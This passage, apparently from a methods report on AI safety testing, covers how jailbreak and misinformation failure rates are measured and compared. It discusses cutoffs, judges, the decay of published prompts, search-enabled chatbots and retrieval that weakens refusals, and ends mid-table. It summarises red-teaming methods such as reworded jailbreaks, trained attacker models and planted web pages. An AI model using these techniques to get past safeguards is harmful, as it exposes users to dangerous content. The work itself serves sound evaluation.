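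Human judges have no training cutoff, but their standards can shift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on pairs of replies from models that had not changed. The share of votes rating both replies bad rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 percentage points a month. Subtracting the trend in votes on the other unchanged models reduced that average to 0.19 points. A tester who had people grade the older items in spring and the newer ones in autumn could mistake such a shift for a cutoff effect. Having people grade all the items in the same weeks, in mixed order, avoids this.

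Both periods also need the same judge. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven language models the same earnings-call transcripts and scoring instructions. The average correlation between the models' rankings of the transcripts was only 0.52. Scoring corporate language is a different task from judging safety, but a change of judge between periods could produce a gap by itself.

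The day of the test can affect the result, because many chat models receive the current date in a hidden instruction. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) reran 786 jailbreak prompts that had all worked on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, when the date was set to 26 April 2026. Rerunning them with the same date produced identical replies. With eight other dates between 2024 and 2026, only 68% to 85% of the prompts still worked.

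The researchers had selected prompts that succeeded on one date, so any change could only lower the success rate. The result therefore doesn't show that some dates make the model safer overall. On a separate set of harmless prompts, no date in that range significantly changed how often any of six models refused. But a tester who compares stored successes from one month with new attempts from another should keep the date constant. None of the 11 widely used testing programs that Zahran and colleagues examined does this by default.

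### Test of Time: the same papers, two kinds of question

How a tester turns documents into questions can also create or remove a gap. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted from May 2023 to June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to write questions from theorems in the papers. Each question had a single correct answer that took more than five steps to reach. After automatic filtering and a manual check, 1,643 questions remained.

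The researchers put these questions to eight models from four developers, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.19 percentage points after the cutoff, whereas it should have dropped if the models had been relying on memory of the papers. It rose in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and subject, and fell only for Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini in mathematics, by 5.2 and 3.5 points.

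The average rise was statistically significant, but the researchers' test treated the 16 results as independent, even though all the models in each subject answered the same questions. Most of the rise came from physics, where it averaged 3.6 points, compared with 0.8 in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues could not explain it, but they suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the newer questions easier. If so, the easier questions could also have hidden a small drop.

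They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the same kind of material by removing five important terms from each paper's abstract. This time accuracy fell after the cutoff for all three models they tested on 400 of their own papers, and for three other models on papers from an earlier collection. However, the drops were small, and one model's score rose slightly under one of the three scoring methods.

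| Source | Type of question | Models | Change in accuracy after the cutoff (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 months of papers | Written by o4-mini | 8 | −5.2 to +5.9 |
| 400 of the same papers | Fill in the blank | 3 | −2.3 to −0.7 |
| Earlier collection of papers | Fill in the blank | 3 | −5.3 to −3.5 |
| Wikipedia news events | Original wording | 3 | −7.6 to −1.0 |
| Wikipedia news events | Reworded by o4-mini | 3 | −5.0 to +2.8 |

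Rewording had a similar effect on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems on which earlier researchers had found a clear drop. When o4-mini changed the names and setting of 400 problems but kept the solutions the same, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop. Results were less consistent on the Wikipedia questions, where rewording nearly removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop and turned GPT-4's into a rise, but only reduced GPT-4o mini's from 7.6 points to 5.0.

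An experiment with OLMo 2 7B, a model whose training data are public, examined why the wording had this effect. It used 40 papers known to be in those data and estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's handling of a question about each paper. For fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time and was always in the top three. For questions written by a language model, it ranked first only 17.5% of the time and was in the top three 25% of the time. The model apparently drew on the source text for the fill-in-the-blank questions but mostly did not for the generated ones, even though it had been trained on the papers.

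If a model scores about the same on material from before and after its cutoff, the questions may not depend on memory. The result doesn't show that the model lacks the older material or knows the newer material. For safety prompts, any gap between the two periods is probably larger when the target model has to correct a false claim from memory than when it has to refuse an openly deceptive request.

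A tester should report these two kinds of prompt separately, because an average could hide a large gap in the first kind. The tester also has to use the same method to write the prompts for both periods. If the older prompts come from a published list and a language model writes the newer ones, the prompts will differ in form as well as date. These are inferences from a study of knowledge and reasoning by Zhang and colleagues, who did not test whether models refused harmful requests or corrected false claims.

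### Published prompts lose their force

A prompt's age has its own effect, separate from the age of the event it mentions, since a new prompt can mention an old event. Once a prompt is public, developers can train a model to refuse it or build a filter that recognises it. Older prompts then succeed less often, which makes newer ones look more dangerous even if the target's training data contains equally little about the events in both.

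In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) saw this happen within a year. They collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online and combined a selection of them with questions that OpenAI's rules barred its models from answering. They repeated the test on three successive versions of GPT-3.5, which are now of historical interest only.

| GPT-3.5 version | Question alone, ASR (%) | With prompts from the main groups, ASR (%) | With other shared prompts, ASR (%) |
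|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| June 2023 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 61.4 |
| November 2023 | 41.6 | 10.3 | 16.2 |

The November version answered the plain questions as readily as before, so it had not become more cautious in general. Adding a known jailbreak prompt made it less likely to answer. It refused even to add 1 and 1 when the request included one of the prompts that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves. Changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their highest ASR from 47.7% to 85.7%, so the safeguard evidently depended a good deal on exact wording.

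*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer retest of 11 published attack methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models, found the same general trend. The ASR tended to be lower for newer models, most clearly within a single family. Some methods also did much worse than originally reported, partly because the judge was stricter and required a complete answer to the original harmful question. Smaller models sometimes had a low ASR because they could not follow the attack's complicated instructions. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) also found its own attack much less effective on GPT-5.6 Sol, after model updates and disclosure to developers, than on the models in its original tests.

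A prompt can also become less effective without anyone deliberately fixing the weakness it exploits. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) searched for new attacks on each of four generations of Google's Gemma models. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the successful attacks on one generation also worked on another. Yet new attacks succeeded more often on Gemma 3 (33.7%) than on Gemma 2 (19.0%) or Gemma 4 (12.3%). This ranking is tentative because each model had only three runs. Still, a tester who reused Gemma 2's attacks on Gemma 3 could easily have concluded that Gemma 3 was safer.

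Fixed sets of prompts do not always get weaker against newer models. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) had 26 professional red teamers write 726 new prompts, half of them with images, and used the same set on two generations of four model families. The overall ASR fell for the Pixtral and Qwen models but rose for the GPT and Claude models, whose newer versions also refused less often. The published figures are inconsistent about the size of the GPT increase and about whether text-only prompts became more or less effective, so only the overall direction is of much use. A newer model can do worse on old prompts if its developer has made it more willing to answer.

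A tester can separate the effect of a prompt's age from that of the event's age by writing all the prompts at the same time, with the same attacker model and template. For example, one question about the Harnsby pool could assume a wrong date for the 2025 closure, and another, worded the same way, could assume a wrong date for the 2026 reopening. Neither question would have been public before the test.

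### Comparing two models over two periods

Even with new prompts and a fixed judge, a model may do worse on newer topics because they are harder. Testing a second model whose training data covers those topics can help, because it should also do worse on them if they are harder, but not if the cause is the first model's missing training data.

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) gives an example from outside safety. On one 2020 exam, a base model scored 4.2 points below its own average and the best adapted version scored 6.2 points below its average, so the exam was probably just hard. On a 2015 exam, the base model scored 3.7 points below its average, but a version with further training on exam questions scored 10.7 points below its average. Difficulty alone should have affected both models similarly. The researchers concluded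 that the extra training material covered that exam's topics poorly.

The same reasoning applies to a training cutoff. In the following invented example, Model A's cutoff falls between the two periods, while Model B's training data cover both. Both models receive the same prompts, and the same judge grades all the replies.

| Model | Older items, failures (%) | Newer items, failures (%) | Change (points) |
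|---|---|---|---|
| A, cutoff between the periods | 30 | 55 | +25 |
| B, trained past both periods | 20 | 28 | +8 |

Model B has data about both periods, so its rise of 8 points should come from other causes, such as harder topics. If those causes also raised Model A's failure rate by 8 points, A would have failed on 38% of the newer items without the cutoff. Its failure rate actually rose by 25 points, to 55%, so the estimated effect of the cutoff is 25 − 8 = 17 points. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences.

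A's higher failure rate on the older items doesn't affect the result, because the calculation uses only the changes. The calculation assumes that, without the cutoff, both models' failure rates would have changed by the same number of percentage points. If the other causes multiplied failure rates instead, B's rise from 20% to 28% would be a factor of 1.4, which would take A from 30% to 42% and leave an effect of 13 points. A tester should choose the scale, percentage points or ratios, before seeing the results.

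The estimate also needs many items. With 200 independent items in each of the four groups, the 95% margin of error is about 12.5 points either way, so the true effect could be from about 5 to 30 points. With 1,000 items per group, the margin falls to about 5.6 points. Ten rewordings of one claim do not count as ten independent items, so the real margin could be much wider.

Safety training can easily violate the assumption. Model B is probably newer than Model A, so its developer may have trained it on attacks about the newer events, which A's developer could not have done. Suppose B would have failed on 38% of the newer items without that training, instead of 28%. Its rise would then have been 18 points, and the estimated effect of A's cutoff would be 7 points. The simple calculation gives 17 points because it includes the 10-point effect of B's extra safety training.

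A poor choice of second model causes a similar error. If B refuses almost every request, its failure rate will stay near zero even as the topics get harder, and the calculation will attribute all 25 points to A's cutoff. Zhang and Stadie describe the same problem in forecasting, where a second model too weak to respond to the timing of questions makes the estimate too high.

Testers can check the assumption using earlier periods that both models' data cover. If A's failure rate stays about 10 points above B's in several of these periods, the two models probably respond similarly to changes in topic, though a new kind of topic could still affect them differently. The best pair would be two versions of one model with identical safety training and different pretraining cutoffs, but few testers outside the large developers could afford to make them.

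FutureBench could not use this design unchanged because it had no equivalent of Model B. All six of its models, like Model A, had stated cutoffs between its older and newer events.

### Can one model be enough?

Zhang and Stadie also describe a method that needs only one model with a known cutoff, so the tester doesn't have to find a comparable model. The tester plots results by date and looks for a sudden jump at the cutoff, since topics and general knowledge should change more gradually. In a safety test, the failure rate would have to jump between items dated just before the cutoff and those dated just after. The method requires an accurate cutoff date and many items close to it. If the training data contains little from the final months before the cutoff, the change could also look gradual instead of sudden.

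They tried their methods on leading models and found a clear change at a cutoff in one of them. Five other models had shown a gap in the simple before-and-after comparison, but they found no significant effect with the better methods at the cutoffs they tested. They could have missed a small effect, but the before-and-after gaps were poor evidence of one.

It would take fewer resources to use one recent model as both A and B by telling it to act as if its training had stopped earlier. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this instruction on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. It worked about 82.5% of the time when a question asked directly for a later fact, but only about 19.2% when the later event merely affected the answer. For example, a model told to act as if its training stopped in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should know nothing of the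 pandemic that delayed them. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning succeeded on between 48% and 72% of such questions, but they still used later knowledge too often to stand in for a model that never had it.

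## What changes when the chat model can search the web?

A target model that can search the web is no longer limited to its training data, so its cutoff matters less. If someone asks when the Harnsby pool reopens, the model can find the council's notice and give the right date. But it can also find a page with the wrong date, or link to a page its developer would never want it to recommend. Search results also change from day to day, which makes tests harder to repeat.

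### How a search can go wrong

A chat model that can search the web usually decides whether to search, writes a query, receives a list of titles and short extracts, and may open some of the pages before it replies. A tester who sees only the reply can't tell which of these steps caused a failure.

Some targets don't search when they should. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, compared ordinary Google search with five AI search systems. When GPT-4o could choose whether to search, it consulted less than one page per query on average. It named capital cities correctly without searching, but when the researchers entered a trending query about the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, it replied that he was alive.

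*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) warns that an assistant that accepts a false assumption in the prompt may favour unreliable pages that support it. According to *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models often answer from page extracts alone, so a misleading extract can reach the user even if the full page would have corrected it.

### False claims in the news

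NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims in August 2024 and again a year later. Many of them gained web search between the two tests. The table shows the results from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025).

| Reply | August 2024 (%) | August 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18 | 35 |
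| Gave no answer | 31 | 0 |
| Anything else | 51 | 65 |

The chatbots repeated nearly twice as many falsehoods, but they had also stopped declining to answer. Among the prompts they answered, the share with false claims rose less, from 26% to 35%. If the replies in the last row were corrections, then corrections became more common too. NewsGuard blames unreliable web pages for the increase in falsehoods, but the models and their rules on news questions also changed during the year, so the audit doesn't isolate the effect of search.

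*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports better results from a more recent test. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. They asked six search-enabled chatbots two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and NPR counted muddled replies as failures. Ordinary search engines failed to challenge the stories more often than the chatbots did. A search counted as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood.

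The effect of web search probably depends on what the web contains at the time. The researcher Morgan Wack found, in a working paper cited by NPR, that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A new rumour may therefore be hardest to correct in its first days, before fact-checkers have written about it.

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added one unreliable page, written by a language model, to the real search results for each of 300 harmless questions. GPT-4.1 mini gave the unsafe answer 90.5% of the time when it had to reply from a single search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 4.6% of the time when it could run its own searches. Misinformation misled the models more often than other kinds of bad content, such as advertising or hidden instructions.

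These figures measure how easily a bad page misleads a model and don't show how often users encounter one. The test also includes only questions on which the added page had already misled a smaller model. Still, more searching can help. With a limit of nine searches, GPT-4.1 mini failed 74.3% of the time when it could stop early and 36.7% when it had to use all nine.

### CREST-Search

A harmless reply can still link to a harmful page, and a judge that reads only the reply will miss this. *When Search Goes Wrong* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents CREST-Search, a program built to find such cases. It can send prompts and read replies but cannot see the target's weights, safety filters or search process (a black-box setting). It doesn't plant pages, so it can find only harmful material that is already online.

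Each test combines one of five kinds of harmful content (harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content or violence) with one of three query strategies. In general terms, the strategies change the query's vocabulary, exaggerate its claims or give the target a role. The program then follows these steps:

1. The attacker model writes several queries that look harmless.
2. The target searches the web and replies.
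3. Automatic classifiers check the reply and the pages it cites.
4. If no cited page is harmful, another language model suggests a change and the attacker rewrites the query, for up to ten rounds.

In one experiment, raising the limit from one round of revision to ten increased the success rate for harassment from 34.6% to 73.8%. But repeated revision is slow and costly, so Ou and colleagues also trained a specialised attacker. Experts wrote a few queries, the program refined them, and the successful ones became examples from which GPT-4o mini wrote many more. After further refinement, the researchers removed duplicates and failures and trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on the remaining 1,431 queries, each labelled by strategy and type of content.

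| Attacker | Failures found (%) | Cost per 100 queries | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no examples | 31.1 | $4.10 | 128.5 |
| Untrained, with examples | 49.3 | $2.70 | 89.1 |
| Trained | 80.5 | $1.50 | 49.6 |

The main test used 1,500 queries on the search-enabled versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On average, 80.5% of CREST-Search's queries led to a harmful reply or a harmful cited page, compared with 11.6% for the best of four older methods. The Gemini models failed more often than the GPT models. In 74.7% of the failures that CREST-Search found, only the cited pages were harmful, so about 20% of all its queries led to a harmful reply.

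The older methods were designed to draw out harmful replies, so the comparison favours CREST-Search. The judging was also strict on the targets, because a page counted as harmful if either of two classifiers flagged it. The definition of violence included any depiction of death or assault, which could cover an ordinary news report about a murder. Ou and colleagues report no human check of the flagged pages. They ran each query three times but don't explain how they combined the results.

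Entering the same queries into an ordinary search engine, as NPR did with its questions, would also help. If the search engine listed the same pages, its ranking would be partly at fault, and the chat model's main failure would be not filtering the results.

### Safe documents and less safe replies

Retrieval can also make a model more likely to write something harmful itself. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) with 5,592 harmful questions and eleven models from 2023 or 2024. The researchers asked each question without documents and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. The results were similar whether they told the model to use only the paragraphs or to use its own knowledge as well.

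Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, mostly by giving more unsafe replies. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and it gave them in all 16 risk categories, up from seven. The table separates the results by whether the retrieved paragraphs contained harmful answers.

| Model | No documents, unsafe replies (%) | Safe documents, unsafe replies (%) | Unsafe documents, unsafe replies (%) |
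|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |

Unsafe documents had the larger effect, but they appeared for only 5.3% of the questions. Safe documents accompanied 81.8% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe replies. BiasKG, by contrast, deliberately placed stereotypes in the target's input. The researchers called a paragraph unsafe only when two models agreed, so some harmful paragraphs may have passed as safe, though the researchers found this rule effective when they checked a sample by hand.

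An and colleagues examined three possible causes, one of which is the model's own safety. The ranking of the models stayed mostly the same with retrieval, and many questions that drew unsafe replies without documents also drew them with documents. A developer choosing a model for retrieval can therefore learn something from ordinary safety tests, though the rates of unsafe replies will differ.

The content of the documents is another source of risk. Besides copying harmful material, models sometimes used harmless facts for a harmful purpose. In one case, a model used a text on countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases, models added harmful details from their own knowledge, although they had been instructed to use only the documents.

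The researchers also tested how well each model uses retrieved documents. Gemma 7B seemed to stay safe, but it answered only 42.5% of a set of harmless questions correctly, even though the answers were in the documents, and refused 22.2% of them. Its low rate of unsafe replies is therefore partly due to poor reading. Some other models often ignored the documents. Phi-3 Medium answered 28.8% of the harmless questions correctly when given random paragraphs instead, so it must have answered those from memory. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.3% correctly in the same test, so a general habit of ignoring documents can't explain its rise in unsafe replies.

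An and colleagues suspect that a relevant document makes a topic seem acceptable to the model, which then draws on its own knowledge to be helpful. Safety training seldom includes requests to summarise documents, so it may not prevent this. They did not test this explanation. Their retrieval runs changed the instructions as well as adding documents, so either change could have caused the increase.

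### Why relevant pages weaken refusals

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) paired 320 harmful requests with saved copies of real web pages and told eight open-weight models to read a page and answer from it. A judge scored the replies from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Page supplied | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Unrelated to the request | 1.72 |
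| Relevant, opposing the harmful act | 2.25 |
| Relevant, helping with the harmful act | 2.91 |

An unrelated page did not raise the score, so the instruction to read a page cannot be the whole cause. A relevant page raised it even when the page warned against the act. The harmful details in those replies often did not appear on the page, and hiding the words that identified the subject restored refusals. Both findings support the idea that relevant text leads a model to use harmful knowledge it already has.

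Timing also mattered a little. Across all the relevant pages, the average score was 2.66 when the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request and 2.44 when it fetched the page before seeing the request.

The effect was much smaller on some commercial models. Pages opposing the harmful act raised the average score by 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. Results from small open-weight models therefore don't reliably predict how much search weakens the leading models.

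When Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave models access to the open web in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, the quality of Llama 3.2 3B's answers to factual questions rose from 3.30 to as much as 3.68 on a five-point scale. But GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell from 96% to between 85% and 89% on one set of harmful requests, and from 75% to between 57% and 63% on another. In a separate experiment on Llama, better retrieval did not restore refusals, so a developer can't expect a more accurate search tool to restore them.

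Search therefore helps more with uncorrected falsehoods than with harmful compliance. It can give the target information it lacks for correcting a falsehood, and the NPR test suggests that current chatbots often use it well. It doesn't fully solve the problem, as the retrieval experiment on EchoMist also found. To refuse a harmful request, the target usually needs only a rule, so search adds risk with little benefit, except perhaps when the target needs a fact to recognize a disguised request.

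### Making a test repeatable

Repeating the same prompt can lead to different pages and even opposite answers. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, Google's AI Overviews shared only 18% of their pages with the first run, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. On questions with yes, no or mixed answers, 9% to 27% of the AI systems' verdicts changed within five minutes, even with randomness set as low as the systems allowed.

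Most of the short-term variation seems to come from the systems rather than from changes on the web. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) sent 32 consumer questions to four AI search systems. They measured the overlap between two replies as the number of sources they shared divided by the total number of different sources they cited, so two replies that each cite ten sources and share five have an overlap of 5/15, or 33%. The average overlap was 34% to 42% from one day to the next and 32% to 43% for repeats within 24 hours.

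Over longer periods, the pages change too. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) compared which pages of a website ChatGPT cited most in different two-week periods. Periods two weeks apart shared 40% of the variation in how often each page was cited, but periods ten weeks apart shared only 14%. Companies may also intervene after a test. When NPR told Microsoft which queries had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them.

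A tester therefore needs to keep a record of each attempt. For the Harnsby pool, it might look like this:

| What to record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 5 November 2026, 14:10 | Pages and systems change |
| System | Model version, settings, language and country | These can affect the search and the reply |
| Exact query | Why did the council delay the reopening until 17 October? | A false assumption can steer the search |
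| Use of search | Two searches, with their wording | Shows whether the target relied on memory |
| Pages retrieved | Saved copies of the council notice and a local blog | The pages may change or disappear |
| Text the target read | The full notice, but only an extract from the blog | The extract may omit a correction |
| Reply | Full text with its links | Another judge can grade it later |

Saving only the links that a chat model cites is not enough, because the cited pages may no longer exist. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers published 27 articles and deleted them after 11 days, but some AI search systems kept citing them over the next four days. Commercial systems may also hide their search queries or the pages they read but don't cite. The tester should then record this information as unavailable and not assume that the target never searched.

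Testers also need to run each prompt several times. If a target fails on a prompt 30% of the time, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the failure. Five independent runs give testers an 83% chance of catching it, but they should still report how many of the five failed.

Saving search results makes comparisons between models more exact. Dong and colleagues stored their results and gave the same ones to different models, so differences in failure rates could not come from the same search returning different pages. But saved results don't show which pages a live search would find today, so testers who want to know what users are likely to see also need to run the prompts on the live system.

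## How should reported failure rates be read and compared?

Published attack success rates (ASRs) for the same model can differ more than a hundredfold. Anthropic reported an ASR of 0.07% for Claude Fable 5.1 when an attacker tried to subvert the model while it operated a computer. Researchers in Italy measured 8.19% for the same model when the attacker wanted forbidden content. Both figures can be right, because an ASR depends on the prompts, the number of tries, the judge's threshold and what counts as one attempt. For the same reason, GPT-4o's 89.6% in Anecdoctoring and o1's 25.8% in EchoMist can't be used to rank the two models.

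### A test of three Claude models

*Jailbreaks and frontier models* (2026) introduces a study led by Nicola Franco and published by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) in June 2026. The study first covered two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and the institute added Fable 5.1 some months later. The researchers used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, such as cybersecurity and economic crime. An open-weight attacker model without safety training tried to make each target comply. The researchers tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 against four families of attack, but tested Fable 5.1 against only two of them.

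During the attack, a fast scorer flagged replies that looked harmful. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed each flagged reply, which counted as a failure only if at least four rated it harmful. The table covers the two attack families used against all three tested models. The 95% intervals are calculated from the counts.

| Target | Failures | Attempts | ASR (%) | 95% interval (%) |
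|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 426 | 15,652 | 2.72 | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 902 | 15,652 | 5.76 | 5.4 to 6.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,282 | 15,652 | 8.19 | 7.8 to 8.6 |

The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. The intervals are somewhat too narrow, because they treat all attempts as independent even though every request appears twice and many requests are similar.

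The intervals also don't account for differences in how the researchers ran the tests. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker, based on Qwen3-32B, while Fable 5.1 faced a newer one based on Qwen3.8-27B. A stronger attacker would raise Fable 5.1's ASR even if the model were no weaker. The researchers therefore trust the direction of the gap between the two Fable models more than its size. They have not rerun Fable 5 with the newer attacker, so the comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is better controlled.

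### Which prompts, and what counts as an attempt?

One of the attack families not used against Fable 5.1 almost never worked, succeeding in 80 of 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 17 of 46,956 against Fable 5. Pooling all four families would lower the ASR to 2.0% for Opus 4.8 and 0.9% for Fable 5, mostly because this family made up about 70% of the attempts. A reader who compared that 0.9% with Fable 5.1's 8.19% would see a ninefold difference between the two Fable models, but the difference is threefold on matched attacks.

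The subject of the requests can change the ranking too. On cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 failed in 9.2% of the matched attempts, Fable 5.1 in 1.2% and Fable 5 in 0.3%. On criminal and economic requests, Fable 5.1 failed most often, at 13.5%. Fable 5 had the lowest ASR of the three overall but the highest on misinformation, at 21.7%.

Some prompts hardly test safety. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from a published comparison of attacks and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven was borderline and answering two was acceptable. The original researchers had reported an attack success rate above 80% on the political prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

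The attack success rates for the Claude models are calculated per attempt, and each request was attempted twice, once by each attack family. Against Fable 5, one family succeeded 393 times and the other 33 times. If all 33 successes were on requests where the first family also succeeded, Fable 5 failed on 393 distinct requests, or 5.0%. If none were, it failed on 426, or 5.4%. The same calculation gives a range of 8.5% to 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 8.8% to 16.4% for Fable 5.1. A single attempt could also include several messages, since one of the families could revise its prompts over up to three rounds.

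Unanswered prompts also complicate the count, because an empty reply cannot be harmful and so lowers the ASR. Fable 5 returned some text in only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. The next table excludes empty replies.

| Target | Family with up to three rounds, ASR (%) | Family with one prompt, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 3.1 |
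| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.1 | 9.5 |

In the family with several rounds, most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 came from giving no answer. In the other family, the large gaps remained after empty replies were excluded. The rates without empty replies need some caution, because each model left different prompts unanswered and one may have answered an easier set than the other. Someone who wants to know how often harmful text gets through should keep the empty replies in the count. The study used only harmful requests, so it does not show whether Fable 5 also leaves harmless ones unanswered.

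### Repeated tries

Even a low ASR matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each try had an independent 2.72% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 25 tries would be

1 − (1 − 0.0272)²⁵ ≈ 0.50

or about 50%. Real tries are not independent, because 2.72% is an average over requests that differ greatly. Suppose that 2.72% of requests always worked and the rest never did. The average would be the same, but 25 tries at a randomly chosen request would still have only a 2.72% chance of success. If 5.44% of requests worked half the time and the rest never did, 25 tries would raise the chance to 5.44%.

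Attackers also learn from refusals, which can make later tries better, but a developer may block an account that sends many suspicious requests. In the Italian study's multi-round family, more than half of the successes against each Fable model came in the first round, as one would expect if some requests are easy and most of the others are hard.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied this pattern using 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark and several models that are now old. For a single request with success rate p, the chance of success within k tries followed the simple formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The average over all requests rose much more slowly, roughly according to

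−log(average ASR within k tries) ≈ a / kᵇ

where a and b are constants for each model. If b is 0.5, for example, four times as many tries halve the left-hand side, which could mean a rise in the average ASR from 14% to 37%. Progress is slow because some requests have tiny success rates and hold out for thousands of tries. One small Llama model was an exception, since every request eventually worked against it and its average ASR rose faster.

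*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the average follows a clean law of this kind. A tester who has measured 100 tries should therefore be wary of predicting the result of 10,000.

The number of tries can also determine which attack looks better. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one method had an ASR of 89% and another 31%. The first method got 392 replies to each request and needed only one to succeed, while the second got a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies 98% of the time, so the comparison does not show which method is more effective.

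In one study, researchers sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, an old model, 50 times each with high randomness and no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a failure. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, the best method reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Although the two studies used slightly different judges, a new attack that gets 50 tries should have to beat the failure rate from sending the plain request 50 times.

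### A success rate for each prompt

Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, propose measuring how reliably each prompt works. They generated 384 prompts and sent each one to the target 50 times. A prompt that succeeds in 15 of its 50 runs has an estimated success rate of 30%. The average of these rates is the ordinary ASR, but it doesn't show how much they vary between prompts. In this test, many prompts had rates near zero while others worked much more often.

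Suppose two attacker models each write 100 prompts and both have an attack success rate of 10%. Every prompt from attacker A works 10% of the time. Ten of attacker B's prompts always work, and the other 90 never do. With 25 tries per prompt, about 93 of A's prompts would succeed at least once, but only 10 of B's would. A developer could easily reproduce B's ten successes and fix them. A's prompts reveal a weakness that affects more prompts but shows up less often in each, so running each prompt once would miss most of it.

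Freenor and colleagues also used the rates to improve their attacker. They found pairs of similar prompts with very different success rates and had a language model write new instructions based on the contrast. This raised the attacker's ASR more than the same procedure using single-try results, so the repeated runs evidently provided useful information that single tries did not.

Their study has clear limits. Fuel iX, a TELUS Digital product, funded the research and employed most of the researchers. A 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote the prompts, received them and judged the replies. Running each prompt 50 times also leaves some uncertainty. A prompt that fails every time could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%, and one that works in 25 runs has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Testing each prompt only once leaves more uncertainty. In AutoRISE, only about 29% of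 the prompts that had worked against GPT-5.4 worked again.

### When a test finds no failures

A tester can also measure how reliably a technique works across many requests. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They tried 1,000 random combinations of published jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen with expert guidance. They counted a combination only if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

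| Target | Random combinations that passed 75% | Expert-guided combinations that passed 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 |
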